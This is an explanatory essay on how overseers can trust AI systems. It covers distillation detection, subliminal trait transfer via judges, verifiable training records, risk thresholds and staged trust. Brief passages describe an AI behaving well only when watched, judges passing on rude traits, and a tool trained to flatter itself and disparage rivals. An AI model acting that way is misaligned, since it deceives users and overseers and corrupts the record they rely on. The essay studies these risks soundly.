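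SCOUT was tested on 12 public models, which other developers had made by further training two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. It named R1 as the teacher every time, and correctly found that the two original models, from before the distillation, had not been distilled from R1. Rawat and colleagues' method also got all 12 right on mathematics prompts, but at most four on conversation prompts. Twelve correct results are weaker evidence here than they would be for unrelated models, because all 12 had the same teacher and came from only two parents.

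Jang and colleagues also tested 38 newly distilled models with the true teacher removed from the list of candidates. SCOUT did not misidentify any remaining candidate as the teacher, but by the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be about 8%. With the teacher on the list, SCOUT identified it for 33 of the 38 models. Its accuracy falls sharply if the list includes the teacher's close relatives, and enough further training on other text can erase the evidence. The researchers therefore warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't prove that a developer never used it.

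### Accusations between companies

These tests have become relevant to several public disputes. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

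China rejected the July claims and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) that some researchers also objected that there was no evidence of distillation, and others pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

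Account records can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not that it trained on them or how much they helped. Tests like SCOUT can show that a model writes like a suspected teacher, but they can't establish how its developer got the text. Together they would be much stronger evidence than either alone. Even then, closely related candidates are so hard to tell apart that a test might point to the Claude family without showing that the teacher was Fable 5.

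Rawat and colleagues applied their method to open questions about which models had learned from which others. They found signs that QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, may have learned from DeepSeek-R1, which came out two months earlier. When they looked for DeepSeek-R1's teacher, OpenAI's o1 ranked near the top of the candidates. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because leading models have learned from one another so often that an apparent teacher could be related only indirectly.

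### Graders and researchers

A model whose only role in another model's training is to grade outputs leaves much less evidence to find. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one model write lists of numbers and a judge model that favoured a particular animal choose the best and worst list in each batch. Training the first model on those choices shifted its preferences towards that animal, although each comparison conveyed only one bit of information. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

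In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a single score per answer can also be enough to pass on a judge's preference. Their child models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of made-up syllables or numbers, and the judge scored each list by how likely the judge itself would have been to write it. The preference clearly passed on in 17 of the 46 combinations of model, animals and method that they could test. Judges could also pass on undesirable traits, such as a preference for rude answers.

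The effect on each child was tiny, with the judge's particular preference making up only 0.4% to 4% of the judge's total influence on training. To detect such a small effect, Kim and Choi trained pairs of children from the same starting weights on the same prompts, with judges that preferred different animals, and compared the results. An auditor examining Wren 2 has no matching model to compare it with. Aviary could train one with a different grader, but an outsider could not. There appears to be no published test that can identify a grader from the finished model.

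The preference also depended on the judge being closely related to the child. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. An unrelated grader may therefore be safer, but Tang and colleagues found that preferences often passed between unrelated models when the parent scored each word. More detailed scores may transmit more of the grader's traits, and could also leave more evidence for a future test.

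Testing a finished model probably can't reveal whether a parent model wrote the training software or chose which experiments to run. If Heron 3 and a human engineer would have written the same program, the resulting model would be the same. Even if a bug harmed the model, an auditor couldn't tell from the damage who had written the bug. To check for this kind of involvement, an auditor depends on records that the company kept at the time.

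### Records made during training

Ordinary records are easy to falsify. A developer can sign a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file, to prove later that a model is the same one it released. But as Thakur and Khoury point out, any change to the weights changes the hash, so it can't link a fine-tuned model to the original. A signature also proves who made a claim but not whether it is true.

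Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a way to have the computer itself produce the record. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to store keys and detect tampering. Their system, AICert, uses it as follows:

1. When the server starts, the chip records hashes of its basic software, so that any alteration will show.
2. Before training, the system records hashes of the training code and data.
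3. After training, it adds a hash of the new weights and produces a certificate linking all of these.

Anyone with the data can then check that it matches the certificate. The 2024 demonstration covered only fine-tuning, with public data on Microsoft's cloud service. No outsider had audited it, and it did not yet work for training a model from scratch.

Even a perfect certificate that Aviary trained Wren 2 on a certain file would not prove that Heron 3 wrote the text in it, unless Heron 3's server had signed that text when producing it. Similarly, a certificate could prove which code ran, but not who wrote it. It could in principle cover the grading model, since that is one of the programs that runs during training, but the 2024 demonstration did not include this.

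In another approach, called proof of learning, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. A verifier then reruns some stretches of training and checks that the results roughly match the saved weights. Proof-of-training-data schemes use similar records to show which data went into a model. The early demonstrations used small models. Companies also can't produce these records for existing models unless they kept them during training.

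Rerunning a few stretches also reliably catches only widespread fraud. Suppose Aviary divides its training into 1,000 stretches and falsifies ten. A verifier who reruns 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Rerunning 300 reduces this to about 3%, but takes nearly a third of the compute needed to train the model again.

The table compares what each approach can show about the four routes by which one model can influence another.

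| Route | Comparing outputs or weights | Order of training data | Teacher identification | Records made during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Works well, though shared data can mislead comparisons of outputs | Works well if the order is known | Not designed for this | Demonstrated for fine-tuning |
| Training text | Comparing weights misses it, and similar outputs are weak evidence | Untested for distilled models | Works if the teacher is among the candidates and later training has not erased the signs | Can prove which file was used, but not which model wrote it |
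| Grading | No known test | No known test | No known test | Possible in principle |
| Code and research | No test | No test | No test | Can prove which code ran, but not who wrote it or chose the experiments |

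## How far should an overseer rely on unchecked answers?

Overseers often have to act before anyone knows how far a track record carries over or how a developer trained the system. How sure they need to be depends on what they could gain or lose. Suppose acting on an answer brings a benefit B if the answer is right and a loss L if it is wrong, both compared with what the overseer would otherwise do. If the answer has a probability p of being right, acting on it pays on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

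p > L / (B + L)

A café owner might ask an AI system on Friday whether Saturday will be sunny enough to sell extra sandwiches. If the system says yes and is right, the extra sandwiches earn £60. If it is wrong, the owner throws away £40 worth of food. The threshold for relying on a yes is 40 / (60 + 40), or 40%, and a record of 14 right answers out of 20 would be strong evidence that the system is right more often than that.

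The threshold is much higher for the hospital. When its AI system marks a scan as clear, the hospital can send the patient home or pay a radiologist £20 for a second reading. Suppose the radiologist would catch half of the tumours that the system misses, and that a late diagnosis does harm equivalent to £100,000. Skipping the second reading saves £20 if the system is right and loses £49,980 on average if it is wrong. The threshold is 49,980 / 50,000, or 99.96%, so the hospital should skip the second reading only if fewer than 1 in 2,500 clear readings are wrong. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 7,500 clear readings and two years of follow-up without a missed cancer. In the Swedish trial, interval cancers were about four times as common as 1 in 2,500, even with radiologists and AI working together. Some were probably new tumours rather than missed ones, but at these prices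 the hospital should keep paying for the second reading.

The value of p should come from the record for that kind of question, because the system's stated confidence may be badly calibrated.

Sometimes the overseer can pay C to learn the truth before acting. Checking first earns p × B − C on average, because the overseer then acts only on right answers. This beats acting unchecked if C is less than (1 − p) × L, and beats doing nothing if C is less than p × B. If the café owner's system is right 70% of the time, a check is worth at most 30% of the £40 loss, or £12. A check is worth most at the 40% threshold, up to £24, because the owner is least sure there whether to act. Early checks are worth more than this formula gives, since each one also adds to the record that guides later decisions.

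### Losses that cannot be averaged out

The rule relies on later gains to make up for a loss, but some losses prevent any later gains. Suppose a company's AI system proposes a series of investments. Each has a 99% chance of increasing the company's value by 10% and a 1% chance of bankrupting it. The 99% chance of success is above the threshold of 100 / 110, or 91%, so the rule is to invest every time. But the company has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 such investments, and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The average result still looks excellent because a company that survives the first 100 grows nearly 14,000-fold.

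Track records hide this danger. If 1,000 companies followed the same policy, about 366 would remain after 100 investments, all with perfect records. Anyone who surveyed only those companies would conclude that the system never fails.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) argues that for many systems, what matters is the probability of any mishap over a given period. An overseer who will accept a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake in 1,000 decisions needs an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per decision. Showing that would take about 300,000 checks that find no errors, which few overseers will ever have. It is usually easier to make mistakes reversible, for example by keeping backups or delaying large payments for a day.

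Doubt about the evidence matters more as the stakes rise. Strigini (2025) gives an example in slides for a workshop. An assessor is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, but thinks it could be 1 in 100 if that claim is wrong. The overall chance is then

0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

Nearly all of the risk comes from the 10% chance that the main claim is wrong, as it does when one system replaces another, so improving that claim to 1 in a billion would make almost no difference. Strigini suggests looking for a "backup claim" that would hold even if the main one failed. If separate evidence shows that the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim is wrong, the overall risk falls to about 1 in 100,000.

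### Extending trust in stages

When an AI system has only a short track record, an overseer can begin by relying on it where mistakes do little harm, then rely on it more as the record grows. An accountancy firm might first use the system for tax questions where a mistake means only sending in a corrected form. The firm could keep checking a random 20 of each week's 400 answers, even after months without an error, since the system or the questions may change.

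The firm should extend its use to one new kind of question at a time, after checking a batch of answers of that kind. As with the self-driving car in City A and City B, success in one kind of work is only limited evidence of reliability in another. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a car has passed 200 test scenarios in a new setting, and adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old one raises confidence in its safety only from 84% to 90%. Further tests in the new setting raise that confidence more.

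The firm should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw its trust, because errors are easy to explain away once work depends on the system. It might go back to checking everything if three or more of the last 80 checked answers were wrong. A batch of 80 will trigger this rule about 5% of the time if the system's true error rate is still 1%, and 77% of the time if the rate has risen to 5%. But courts may take years to settle some of these questions, so the firm also needs conditions it can observe at once, such as the release of a new version or a jump in disagreements with another system.

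Bishop and colleagues calculate how fast such an expansion can safely go. Their main example is a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Suppose an assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults at all, and has then seen some amount of operation without a mishap. The chance that the next k times as much operation will also be free of mishaps is at least the lowest value, over all x between 0 and 1, of

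(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have got this far without a mishap. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far but common enough to cause trouble later. If P is 90% and k is 5, confidence is lowest, at 94%, when x is about 0.69. So a year without a mishap supports 94% confidence in another five years without one, as long as usage stays the same.

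The table shows how large P must be at the start.

| Future operation compared with past operation | P needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Nearly all of the confidence in the bottom row was there before the system started work. After 1,000 clean uses, someone who was only 50% sure at the start can justify about 200 more at 95% confidence, then repeat the calculation.

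The horizon is an amount of use, so it covers fewer days if use grows. Suppose an AI system has answered 1,000 questions a day for 100 days without a serious mistake, and this record supports trusting five times as many further answers, or 500,000. At the same pace, the horizon would last 500 days. If the company releases the system to the public and use rises to 100,000 questions a day, the horizon will last five days. Bishop and colleagues suggest expanding use in smaller steps when the horizon would otherwise become too short.

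Their result assumes that each use carries the same independent chance of a mishap, and that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that if an assessor doubts that test results are independent, confidence can level off no matter how many more tests the system passes. The calculation would also no longer apply after a single mishap, because that would prove the system has a fault.

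The starting belief is the hardest part to justify for AI. Nobody could be 90% sure that a language model never errs, but someone might be that sure that it will never pay the wrong account if separate software checks every account number against an approved list. Bishop and colleagues do not expect much confidence in perfection for cars on public roads either, so for the first test drives they substitute confidence that accidents are extremely rare. This gives nearly the same answer over a short period. An AI system that behaves well only while someone is watching would violate the assumptions more seriously, because its clean record would be weak evidence of how it behaves unwatched.

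Anthropic has introduced a stage of this kind for its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company will also voluntarily wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

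Two weeks is long enough to notice a fault as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, which showed up in ordinary use within days, but far too short to learn whether a model's judgement on slow research questions is sound. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, someone 90% confident at the start could, after two weeks without a fault, trust the model for ten more weeks of similar use. But the wait postpones using the model to build the next one, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to that use, and the value of the wait depends on what people test during it.

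### How people and AI agents decide whom to check

Many people extend trust in stages on their own. Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. By about 750 sessions, users do so over 40% of the time, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving every step.

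Trust may not explain all of the rise. Anthropic points out, in a text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some users may be changing the default settings to suit themselves as they learn how the product works. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

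Approving each step may be a weaker check than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not in itself a mistake. The value of the check depends on whether the refused 3% include the dangerous requests. A user who approves 97% at random would stop only 3% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also reports that its automatic alternative did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, although the company has a commercial interest in people letting its agent work for longer.

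Relying on AI for the wrong task can leave people worse off than having no AI. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants. AI improved the consultants' speed and quality on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the system's ability, those using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The experiment used GPT-4. Newer systems might well solve that task, but they have limits of their own that users can't easily see. The paper also cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to the people judging them.

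AI agents also have to decide whom to check. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with a game in which four agents try to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team needs all four answers for the password. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if nobody submits a password in a round, a random agent dies. Three agents ran on the model under test, while Chen scripted when the fourth would be right or wrong. Chen then compared agents that remembered earlier games with agents that did not.

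| Model | Checks per game with no memory | With a partner that is always right | With a partner that was wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models checked 60% to 85% less when their partner had always been reliable. A single early error delayed that trust for most of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as it would have with a stranger. The timing of errors also mattered, which a simple count would miss. When the partner made two errors in a row at the start, Sonnet directed 57% of its later checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the two errors were four games apart.

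Gemini 2.5 Flash checked constantly and had the worst scores, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password. That result depends on the game's heavy penalty for delay, which lowers the threshold for acting. An agent deciding whether to delete a company's records should be much more reluctant to act. Chen ran only five to ten series of games for each condition with memory, all with simple arithmetic. The partner in the reliable condition was never wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would keep checking a partner that was right 95% of the time.

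### Who should keep the record?

A developer that keeps its own record can choose which answers to check and which results to publish. In *The Levels of Trust*, Goldhaber imagines a travel adviser that gives excellent advice about Paris until one day it urges everyone to go to Des Moines, where the company that owns it is based. Governments and advertisers would also have reasons to press the company for biased answers.

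Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, offers one solution in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Political opponents would each train an AI system to predict events accurately, or test one trained by someone else. They would then use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it treats as true. If systems from left and right and from rival countries kept giving the same answers, people who distrust one another could still trust those answers. Shulman compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing on when the dinosaurs lived.

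This would make it much harder for one company to bias the answers secretly. It would protect less against honest mistakes, which different models often share. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the parties also used different data and scored their systems on forecasts whose outcomes nobody knew. Shulman acknowledges that people who can't run such tests would still have to decide whose claims to believe.

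Those people need someone to do the testing for them. Finnveden proposes independent evaluators to certify systems as truthful, and a non-partisan government agency that would use AI to advise on policy. The agency would be modeled on the US Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to depend less on figures from the president's staff. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, and none disagreed.

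Finnveden also recommends getting people to agree on methods before they know the answers. Two parties might accept a method for forecasting the effects of a tax cut while neither knows which side the forecast will favour. Once the forecast is out, the losing side has a reason to call the method unreliable. Starting early would also give the evaluators time to build their own track record.

An evaluator needs to report more than an accuracy figure. Konrad and colleagues propose a standard called Verification Coverage, which assesses one use of a system, such as reading scans at a particular hospital. It has six components:

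| Component | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved purpose? |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, and how well? |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures and gradual changes after release? |
| Accountability clarity | Is a named person or organisation responsible? |
| Contestability | Can the people affected get reasons and appeal? |
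| Revocation readiness | Who will withdraw the system, and on what conditions? |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and properly documented and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A system with excellent test results but no plan for withdrawing it therefore scores 0. Konrad and colleagues chose this rule because an average would let strong components hide a missing one. Monitoring is often missing. They cite a review in which only 9% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the US included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

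The standard is useful for finding gaps, but a score of 1 doesn't show how much evidence there is. A hospital that has followed up 500 patients and one that has followed up 50,000 could both get full marks for monitoring, so an overseer would still need to see the track record itself.

Good records are of little use if people have stopped comparing tools. Forethought warns of "trust lock-in", in which people adopt a tool because they trust it, and others trust it because so many people have adopted it. A mediocre early product could then keep its position after better ones appear, especially if its developer has trained it to praise itself and disparage its rivals when users ask which adviser to trust.

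Finnveden's plan carries this risk too, since an early start helps bad institutions as much as good ones. Forethought replies that some tool will get the early advantage anyway, so careful developers should not leave the work to others. It recommends making tools open to inspection, and suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives publish evaluations, which may cost less than building rival tools. If those evaluators keep a private set of questions with known answers, a newcomer could show that its tool beats the established product without first winning over that product's users.
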